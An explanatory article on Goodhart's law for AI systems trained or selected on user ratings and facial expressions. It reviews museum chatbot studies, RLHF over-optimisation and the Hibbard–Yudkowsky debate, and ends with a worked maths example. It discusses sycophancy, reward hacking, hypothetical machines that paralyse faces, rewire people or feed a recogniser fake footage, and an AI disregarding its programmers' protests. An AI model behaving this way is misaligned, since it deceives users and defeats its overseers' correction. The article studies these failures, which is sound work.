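# Goodhart's law when AI systems are scored by user satisfaction ratings and facial expressions

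## How user reactions become a score, and what Goodhart's law says about it

Developers of chatbots, robots and other AI systems often judge their work by how people react to it. They collect star ratings, thumbs-up clicks and questionnaire answers, and some also film users and try to read satisfaction from their faces and posture. The intended goal is what the designer wants the system to achieve, usually some real benefit to the user. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of that goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing the money supply, but the same concern applies to any AI system that developers choose or train for its ratings.

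### From benefit to score

*Chatbot in the Museum*, by Schaffer, Schwaetzer and colleagues, describes a field test from spring 2022 in which 108 visitors to the Städel Museum in Frankfurt asked a phone app 2,406 questions about 13 exhibits. An annotator marked 61.6% of the answers as correct. Visitors who got a larger share of correct answers did not rate the app any better. The correlations with four scales of user experience ranged from −0.07 to 0.01, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Visitors who thought the app's synthetic voice was better did tend to rate the app higher (correlations of 0.24 to 0.52). Some visitors said that a wrong answer might still contain something interesting about the painting or the artist.

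The study has limitations. Only one person marked the answers, and about a hundred raters are too few to rule out a weak correlation. The same people also rated both the voice and the experience, which tends to raise the correlation between those ratings. The study would still have detected a strong effect of correctness, but it found none.

Several things lie between a visitor's benefit and the number on a developer's screen:

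1. the benefit itself, here whether the visitor leaves knowing something true;
2. the satisfaction the visitor feels;
3. the sign the visitor gives, such as a rating, a smile or a second visit;
4. the reading of that sign by a satisfaction estimator, a model that predicts satisfaction from ratings, text or behaviour;
5. the final number that developers try to raise.

Any of these links can fail on its own. People can be satisfied with an answer that doesn't benefit them if they cannot tell it is wrong. In *NarraGuide* (Hu, Sato and colleagues, 2025), 20 people toured a geology museum remotely through a wheeled robot that used the language model GPT-4 to talk. Several called the robot knowledgeable, but three participants with professional experience in geology found its knowledge generic and basic. The interviews showed that false information was hard to detect without a background in the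 subject. The visitors who most needed correct answers were therefore the least able to recognize wrong ones and rate them lower.

A user's visible reaction may not match what they feel. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People also often react some time after an event, or in anticipation of it. Others show very little. In *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild*, Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert (2025), who filmed visitors talking to a robot in a Bonn museum, mention that users make few nods, head-shakes or expressive faces.

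The estimator can also miss a sign that any human reader would catch. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in a set of chatbot conversations by hand and used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for praise and complaints. The model found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

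A satisfaction score can mislead even when each user's reaction is read correctly. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is fair, but the next person may want cheese. When a model sorted complaints from real conversations for the paper, it classified only 47.9% as relevant to everyone asking the same question. What goes into the average also matters. In Bonn, the satisfaction score was the mean of five questionnaire items, covering matters such as turn-taking and willingness to talk to the robot again. None covered whether the answers were right, although a language model improvised a reply whenever the robot's question-and-answer database failed.

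### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a questionnaire answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that somebody else interprets as a judgement, such as a smile, a glance, a mouse movement or a return visit. Much of it consists of social signals, meaning facial expression, gaze, posture, gesture, distance and tone of voice.

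Developers like explicit feedback because its meaning is comparatively clear, but it is hard to get enough of it. Schiffmann and colleagues note that asking for feedback during a conversation interrupts it, and asking afterwards may get few replies. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user. People already scowl at robot vacuum cleaners without being asked for feedback, and Cui and colleagues wanted to use such reactions. They expected these reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret.

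Typed replies in a chat fall between the two. "Could you label the y-axis?" is a request, but it also implies that the first plot fell short. Liu and colleagues count such replies as implicit feedback. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained some. Most of it was negative. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users who were pleased that the model had gone along with an improper request. Those users really were satisfied, so a score based on satisfaction would reward the model for complying with improper requests.

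Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints to improve a model helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the failure to the way researchers measured improvement. They had a large model damage good answers, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then had the same model and a small one repair the answers with and without a simulated user complaint. The complaint raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

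An automated judge, itself a language model, often failed to pick the repair that worked. When only the repair made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred it 80.9% of the time for the small model's repairs but 54.6% for the large model's. On complaints from real conversations, the figures fell to 54% and 34%. Those two figures deserve less weight, because the check on whether a repair had worked agreed poorly with human annotators there (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, against 0.81 for the deliberately damaged answers). Even on the deliberately damaged answers, though, the users' complaints contained information that the judge lacked, which is a good reason to use human reactions even though they are noisy.

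### Evaluating, selecting and training

The effect of a bad score depends on how developers use it. If they use the score only to evaluate a finished system, they may misjudge it, but the system itself doesn't change.

Using the score for selection is riskier. Suppose a museum team tries twenty versions of its chatbot and keeps the one that visitors rate highest. If the pattern from Frankfurt holds, the winner will probably have a pleasant voice, but its accuracy will be left to chance. The more versions the team tries, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of something the team does not care about. Best-of-n selection applies the same method to single answers, with the system producing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. An evaluation score becomes a selection score once a team uses it to choose what to release, often without anyone deciding that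 it should.

Training goes further, since it changes the system's behaviour step by step towards whatever raises the score, including tricks that no designer would have thought to try. Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes a system to raise its score. A rating that worked well when it was only used to measure the system can fail under enough optimisation pressure.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to apply that pressure. The system, called the agent, takes an action in some state, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. In a driving game that Cui and colleagues built, the agent gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a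 parked car. Nothing else changed the score, so training on those points alone would give the agent no incentive to take anything else into account.

Nobody can write an exact scoring rule for helpful answers, so developers train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, or mark single answers up or down, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions then serve as the score for training the AI system. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who covers this subject in his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy" because the model imperfectly captures the data, and the data imperfectly capture what people want. Errors can enter because the reward model can't represent people's preferences, because it has fitted the quirks of its training examples, or because the AI system is then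 optimized too strongly for its score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that already writes fluently, collect human judgements of its answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers that score well. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which real quality improves early in training and later declines, while the reward keeps climbing. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model also scores well on new examples, but the reward model's score is a faulty measure of quality. Training on preferences is still useful. Lambert notes that it improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following, as well as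 chattiness, in the open Tülu 3 models.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Other countries had similar trouble. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account on a central-banking blog, central banks in the early 1970s began to target a measure of the money supply to control inflation. Each picked the measure that had, until then, moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst in the measures the banks had picked.

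At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The paper, *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), was published there and reprinted in 1984. Goodhart later called the line a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It describes a tendency and does not specify how much pressure a measure can take before it fails.

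Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data was collected. Changing how people use the number changes those conditions. In the museum, visitors' smiles might track good answers well until somebody builds a robot to make visitors smile.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same years. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to some of its questions. Campbell thought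 achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but lost their value when the scores became the aim. His conclusion goes further than Goodhart's remark because it includes harm to the teaching itself, as well as scores that stop being informative.

The version most people quote is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examined the spread of audits in British universities. Lambert credits it to a 1996 chapter on accountability by Keith Hoskin, which Strathern's paper cites. The wording is blunter than Goodhart's. It replaces "will tend to collapse" with "ceases", so a reader could conclude that every target fails at once.

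Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have come to interpret the original statement broadly, and distinguish several ways in which over-optimising a metric goes wrong. In the monetary and schooling cases, people noticed the target and changed what they did. The same can happen with machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study scoring algorithms, of the kind that lenders use to allocate credit, whose subjects may manipulate the data. But a chatbot's behaviour can shift towards a score even if nothing in the system represents that score as a target, because the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well.

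### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In ordinary English, the word means servile, insincere flattery to gain favour. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this sense assumes somebody with a motive. Applied to a language model, the term describes a pattern in the answers, whether or not anything like a motive lies behind it.

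Researchers define sycophancy differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several definitions. Cotra's, from 2021, covers doing whatever makes a person happy in the short term regardless of later consequences, while a popular one from Sharma and colleagues covers only answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. The narrower definition is easier to test because an experimenter can check an answer against the facts, but it misses harmful answers that contain no false statement. For example, someone who is told that quitting a job on impulse is brave may end up worse off. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting along with the user and keeping to the truth, and sorts cases by what the model aligns itself with, how it changes its answer and how serious the consequences are.

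Batzner and colleagues count five main ways of measuring sycophancy in language models, and criticize the research for not testing whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This gap matters more for deciding what to call sycophancy than for judging its harm, because flattery can raise a rating even when nobody notices it. According to Lambert, training produces sycophancy when the preference data give more weight to supportive, confident answers than to accurate ones, because reinforcement learning then teaches the model to agree with the user.

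## The argument over machines rewarded by human smiles

Long before developers trained chatbots on ratings, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed rewarding machines for the happiness they could detect in people's faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that such a machine would be a disaster. The two argued about it in public for years, though neither had a system to test. Their dispute still matters because it brought out several ways a smile can fail as a score, and better face recognition would fix only some of them.

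### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. Hibbard did not think Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, were a good way to keep such machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes like a lawyer. Hibbard preferred to give machines values that would guide their learning, as hunger and pain guide an animal's.

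Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's expressions, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into a more intelligent machine, where its estimates of satisfaction would drive reinforcement learning, with positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were unhappy. Hibbard also wanted the machine to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth and to treat those predictions as reward, so even the first version of his plan took account of more than people's immediate expressions.

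Hibbard warned engineers not to reduce a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. He thought machines should instead act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He also argued that machines should have no values in their own interest, not even a desire for human company, since some people prefer to be alone. He suggested rewarding a machine when people wanted to be with it, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them.

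That last suggestion has held up less well than the other cautions. Seeking out a machine's company is implicit feedback, much like returning to an app, and a machine can get that feedback because it is good company or because it is hard to leave.

### Drugs, mannequins and smiley faces

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a drug, which he called "euphoride", or an enormous number of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy Hibbard's measure without improving anyone's life. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, so its designers would see nothing wrong while they could still correct it.

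Hibbard answered the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that an intelligent machine would consider the long-term effects of its behaviour instead of taking the most immediate reward. It would learn that happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. Babies begin by responding to warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple responses grow into rich values about their mothers. Hibbard gave the example that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice had never tempted him to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

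The example describes a man who already cares about his wife as well as about the sound. A machine rewarded only for the sound could learn the same facts about family life but act on them only while doing so was the easiest way to produce the sound. Hibbard fairly complained in return that the same objection applies to any values that designers define by something observable, not only to smiles. He thought the Singularity Institute's own guidelines escaped the objection only by leaving their value words undefined, which would let designers interpret them however they liked.

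Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the argument in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, which quoted Hibbard's proposal. He imagined engineers training a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then giving a superintelligence the network's output as its goal. He asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

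Yudkowsky (2006), replying to the first message, argued that Hibbard was imagining a sensible intelligence that inspects its reward code and rejects it if it is silly. There is no separate intelligence to do this, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI cannot yet make molecular smiley faces, nobody corrects it for counting one as a smile. Once it can, its programmers' frantic frowns count for little against a vast number of smileys.

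### Telling things apart and classifying them

Six days later Yudkowsky (2006) conceded that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human one. Even a trivial program can do that, since the pixels differ. It remains unclear which images the machine will classify as positive, because nothing in the images themselves determines this.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with two sets of examples. The first is the training data, labelled by the programmers. The machine encounters the second only after becoming superintelligent. Two rules, here called "human smiles" and "smile shapes", classify every training example the same way but differ on the second set.

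| Example | Programmers' label | "Human smiles" rule | "Smile shapes" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| A new human smile | None yet | Positive | Positive |
| Molecular smiley faces | None yet | Negative | Positive |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | None yet | Negative | Negative |

A machine that learned either rule would have a perfect training record. People choose the first rule because they know what they want the machine to do. They would classify smiles differently for another task. Someone sorting artworks, for example, would count the Mona Lisa's smile, although it is only paint.

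A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A rule assigns yes or no to each image, which gives 2^N possible rules. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining rules, so m different labelled images leave 2^(N−m). A million labels barely reduce the exponent. The labels therefore cannot pick out the intended rule without the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

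Ordinary testing may not expose the wrong choice either. Yudkowsky retells a story, which may be invented, about a US Army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a network on 100 photographs, and it classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test photographs had the same flaw as their training photographs, so testing on them could not reveal it.

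Hibbard (2006) had already answered the first version of this argument. He argued that humans understand one another because they broadly agree about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the same classifications if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. He had changed his proposal along these lines in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement, and another would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness recognised by the first. By 2006 he had rejected the hard-wired recogniser of 2001 and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it.

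Yudkowsky saw the same problem in rewarding the machine when people agree with its idea of happiness, since it could fill the galaxy with molecular speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" Much depends on whether the machine shows people each strange new case before acting on it. If it does, their consensus can correct the rule, and nobody would approve the smileys, but if it acts first, the consensus comes too late.

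Progress in machine learning since 2008 supports Hibbard on one point. Yudkowsky's count of possible rules is correct, but it does not determine which rule a system will learn, and modern neural networks often learn the ones people intended. Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope of getting winning chess moves by training a neural network on winning and losing games. The strongest chess programs now use neural networks to evaluate positions, although they also search ahead. Today's chatbots can explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But a system can have that knowledge without its reward depending on it. And a recogniser that does well on photographs people happen to take may still fail on images that another system has found by searching for high scores.

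Yudkowsky also had an objection that does not depend on classification errors. Suppose Hibbard taught the machine exactly which human expressions count as smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky wrote, it would tear off a human face, fix it in a permanent smile and make endless copies.

### Bostrom's frozen smiles and Loosemore's reply

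The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which designers give an AI the final goal "Make us smile" and it paralyses human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. Bostrom calls this a perverse instantiation, a way of satisfying a goal that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher explains that designers might miss the danger because human habits of thought would lead them to picture the AI telling jokes and filter out other methods.

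Changing the goal from smiles to happiness does not remove the problem. In an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom suggested that an AI told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in people's brains. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the standard answer to the obvious objection that such an intelligent machine would know what its designers had meant. The answer is that the machine would know, but its goal is to make people smile, which is different from doing what the designers meant.

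Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, rejects that answer in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He argues that any such machine would know its own reasoning was fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. For the scenario to work, the machine must reply that it does not care when its programmers point out that its plan violently conflicts with what they wanted. It would then be treating its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and considers it incoherent.

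Loosemore traces the mistake to picturing AI as a logic engine with explicit goal statements. Nobody has built such a machine with anything near human abilities. Human brains seem to work by balancing many weak constraints at once, and a machine built that way would take far more context into account. Loosemore expects even a badly designed logic engine to detect its own contradiction and redesign itself along those lines.

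This is a good reply to anyone who says that a future AI *will* tile the galaxy, since nobody can be certain what a kind of machine that does not exist would do. But Loosemore's prediction that a dangerous machine would repair itself is no better supported by examples. His argument also confuses two kinds of error. The programmers' protest is evidence that they chose the wrong goal, but not that paralysed faces would produce fewer smiles. A machine could treat all its reasoning about how to get smiles as fallible, check it carefully and find no mistake in the plan.

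The programmers' protest can affect what the machine does only if its design gives their intentions some authority. Yudkowsky thought that checking with them would be a very good idea, but warned, in a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult them before acting would rewire them before consulting them. This objection is sound if the machine must obey the consultation rule before every action. It is weaker if the programmers' approval is just another quantity for the machine to increase, because rewiring their brains would increase it. Requiring the programmers' permission is therefore safer in this respect than scoring their approval, provided the machine cannot get round the rule.

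A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Loosemore's essay objected that the scenarios are only illustrations. Designers can probably guard against any particular disaster, but they cannot expect to foresee every one. This claim is more modest than a prediction about smiley faces, and a thought experiment can better support it. One coherent case, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute the idea that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness must serve people's happiness.

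These stories cannot establish how likely their outcomes are, because they all assume a machine that plans to maximise its score and has almost unlimited power over matter. Mathematics and experiments, including some with real agents trained on faces, are needed to find out whether training produces such a planner and how much optimisation pressure a recogniser can take before it fails.

### What a perfect recogniser would fix

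The examples so far involve three different failures, and people on both sides often moved between them without notice.

In the first case, the estimator counts an object, such as a smiley face or a mannequin, as a happy person. A museum robot would make the same mistake if its camera scored a laughing portrait on the wall instead of the bored visitor in front of it.

In the second case, the machine makes people smile without making them happy. In Bostrom's example, it paralyses real people's faces into smiles, so a recogniser that reports a human smile is correct each time. The museum robot can do this harmlessly by asking visitors to smile for a photograph.

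In the third case, the machine changes the person. Somebody with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre may smile and feel happy, so the smile is sincere and the machine reads it correctly. A gentler method would be to lower people's expectations until poor service satisfied them.

In 2006, Hibbard argued in his defence that recognition would improve until it matched or exceeded human judgement. How much that would help depends on what the recogniser is built to recognise.

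| What the recogniser always identifies correctly | Estimator fooled | Sign without the feeling | Person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Fixed | Remains | Remains |
| Happiness at this moment | Fixed | Fixed | Remains |
| Satisfaction with life over the long term | Fixed | Fixed | Remains |

Scoring an AI on long-term satisfaction instead of momentary happiness helps avoid rewarding it for giving people drugs that feel good but ruin their lives, as Hibbard argued in 2003, but it doesn't help if the AI changes people so that they are permanently content. Loosemore quotes an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation, in which a superintelligence rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Even a perfect recogniser of long-term satisfaction would give those people a high score, because they really would be satisfied.

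Even the "fixed" entries hold only if the recogniser receives true information. A machine that controls the camera could show a perfect recogniser a recording of happy people. To address this problem, which researchers call self-delusion, Hibbard later proposed scoring the state of the world as the machine's own model represents it, instead of the raw observations.

A perfect recogniser would also not solve the problem seen at the Städel Museum, where visitors who received more wrong answers from the chatbot rated it no lower. If those visitors were content, a machine built to make people happy had succeeded, and only a designer who wanted them to learn something true would count it as a failure.

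### Hibbard's admission and the replacement

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitting that the machine in the original idea, and in the versions of 2004 and 2008, would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This was a different problem from the smiley-face claim Yudkowsky had made famous, which Hibbard still thought was wrong and now called moot. Hibbard credited the general point about modifying people to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI and to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey.

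This is the third failure, and Yudkowsky's 2003 example of a drug had already come close to it. Hibbard replied then that an intelligent machine would know what makes people happy. But that knowledge would be about people as they are, and a powerful machine could change them. In 2006 Hibbard listed six conditions for a fairer test of the proposal, including that the machine recognise emotions as well as any human, treat death as the greatest unhappiness and give unhappiness extra weight. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. The conditions blocked some bad outcomes, such as killing unhappy people to raise average happiness, but none stopped the machine from changing what people found satisfying.

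Hibbard presented a replacement in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper at AGI-12, a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper divides the work between two agents. The first agent only learns. It observes people while many separate, human-level AI systems talk with them, and builds a model of the world that includes each person's values. It looks for the most probable explanation of a record that is already complete. Because its report cannot alter that record, it can improve its score only by modelling the record more accurately.

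The second agent acts in the world and uses the model to score possible futures. An obvious method would be to ask how satisfied each person would be in a given future, but then the agent could raise the score by changing the person. Hibbard instead asks how each person, *with the values they have now*, would rate that future. In simplified notation, the score of a future w is

S(w) = (1/n) × Σ f(u_d(w)),

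where the sum runs over the n people d on a list that the designers draw up when the agent starts, and u_d(w) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that person d's present values give to w. Suppose someone would rate life in a jar 0.05 today and 1 after rewiring. The obvious method would use the 1, while Hibbard's uses the 0.05, so rewiring gains the agent nothing. The fixed list removes a related temptation, which is to create new people who are easy to please.

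The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones, so the agent gains most by helping the worst off. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), for example, lifting one person from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.087 to the sum, while lifting another from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.054. This function expresses mathematically Hibbard's 2001 request for a machine that gives most help where people need it.

To obtain the ratings, the second agent lets a simulated version of each person briefly explore a simulation of the future and then asks for a number. Hibbard acknowledged that exploring a future differs from living in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for such a function. He offered no proof that the agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would never cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum. That conclusion holds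 only if the first agent has modelled people correctly. The number is also still a rating, and a person may miss what is wrong with a future during a short visit.

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at the conference. Hibbard was more worried about politics. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, he was less afraid of an AI that failed to learn human values than of one that accurately knew the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else for them. Reading smiles more accurately would not prevent this, because the AI would already be reading the right signs, but from its owners rather than from people in general.

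Fixing people's present values as the standard has its own drawback, because people's values also change for good reasons, and new people are born. Hibbard therefore thought the agent should periodically update its list of people and relearn everyone's values, but he saw risks in letting its goal evolve. If the agent's actions have meanwhile altered what people want, the next update will adopt those altered values as the standard. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wholeheartedly agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer human preferences. He still found it an interesting question how people today would rate a future in which their own values had changed.

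## What the mathematics shows about optimising an imperfect score

In a simplified model, researchers can work out exactly how strongly a score can be optimised before it fails and which errors make it fail. Thought experiments about smiling faces leave both questions open, but the model's answers hold only as far as its assumptions do.

### Four ways for a score to come apart from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by their cause.

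In the regressional variant, the score is the goal plus noise. A museum that keeps the best-rated of its twenty chatbots selects partly for quality and partly for luck, such as a week of cheerful visitors. The winner's ratings will probably drop the next month. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it does little harm on its own, because the best-rated chatbot is still the most likely to be the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest variant to overcome. Someone who knows how noisy the ratings are can use Bayes' rule to discount high ones.

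In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the score far outside the range in which anyone checked it. Suppose visitors who smile more on ordinary tours enjoy them more. A robot tuned to get the most smiles may end up in situations those tours never included, such as a crowd laughing because the robot keeps driving into a wall. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through a relation that curves outside the range they checked. Or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds it was not built for.

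The causal variant arises when the score is correlated with the goal, but intervening to raise the score does not advance the goal. For example, good tours make people smile. If people also smile back at a smiling robot, a designer can raise the smile count by painting a smile on the robot, without improving the tour.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires another party with its own aims. Suppose the company that supplies the museum's chatbot knows that the museum renews contracts based on star ratings. The company could ask for ratings only from visitors who have just thanked the chatbot. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, along with the story, perhaps untrue, of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

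### A worked example with substance and flattery

Suppose every answer a chatbot might give has a level of substance, S, and a level of flattery, F. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about two thirds of answers fall between −1 and 1 on each. They are independent, so an answer's flattery does not predict its substance. Users like both equally, so the rating is R = S + F.

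The developers now generate 16 answers and keep the one with the highest rating.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up. R therefore has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The best of the 16 ratings therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.
3. S and F play identical parts in R, so on average each supplies half of any given rating. The winning answer has an expected substance of about 1.25 and an expected flattery of about 1.25.

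The effect on the user depends on how harmful flattery is. Let the user's benefit be U = S − cF, where c is the harm done by one unit of flattery. The expected benefit is 1.25 if flattery is harmless (c = 0), about 0.62 if c = 0.5, and about −0.62 if c = 1.5. The last is worse than picking an answer at random, which gives an average benefit of 0. The expected rating is 2.50 in all three cases, so the developers cannot tell from the ratings how harmful the flattery is.

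More selection always helps when c = 0.5 and always hurts when c = 1.5. For the benefit to rise and then fall, the harm has to grow faster than the flattery. Let U = S − 0.5F², so that a little flattery does almost no harm and a lot does a great deal. The square also penalises strongly negative flattery, which can be thought of as rudeness. The expected benefit for answers with a given rating R can be derived in three steps.

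1. Expected substance is R/2, as before.
2. Flattery also averages R/2, but it varies around that average with a variance of 0.5, because answers with the same rating can mix substance and flattery differently. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so F² averages R²/4 + 0.5.
3. Expected benefit is therefore R/2 − 0.5(R²/4 + 0.5).

This gives −0.25 at a rating of 0, 0.25 at 2, −0.25 at 4, and −1.75 at 6. The peak is at R = 2 because each extra point of rating brings half a point of substance, while the harm from the flattery it adds grows with R and equals that gain at R = 2.

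The next table shows what happens as the developers choose from more answers.

| Answers to choose from | Average rating of the winner | Benefit if U = S − 0.5F | Benefit if U = S − 1.5F | Benefit if U = S − 0.5F² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.1 |
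| 1,000 | 4.58 | 1.15 | −1.15 | −0.6 |

The last column shows the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The best-rated of 1,000 answers serves the user slightly worse than a random one, even though rating and benefit have a correlation of 0.58 across all answers. A team that checked its ratings on ordinary answers would still find them a decent guide.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

Flattery and substance do not compete in this example, but in practice they often do, since a short answer that opens with compliments has less room for corrections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes a person cares about, and give a robot a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

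One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the score counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the total reaches its maximum of 20. The score is still rising, so the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

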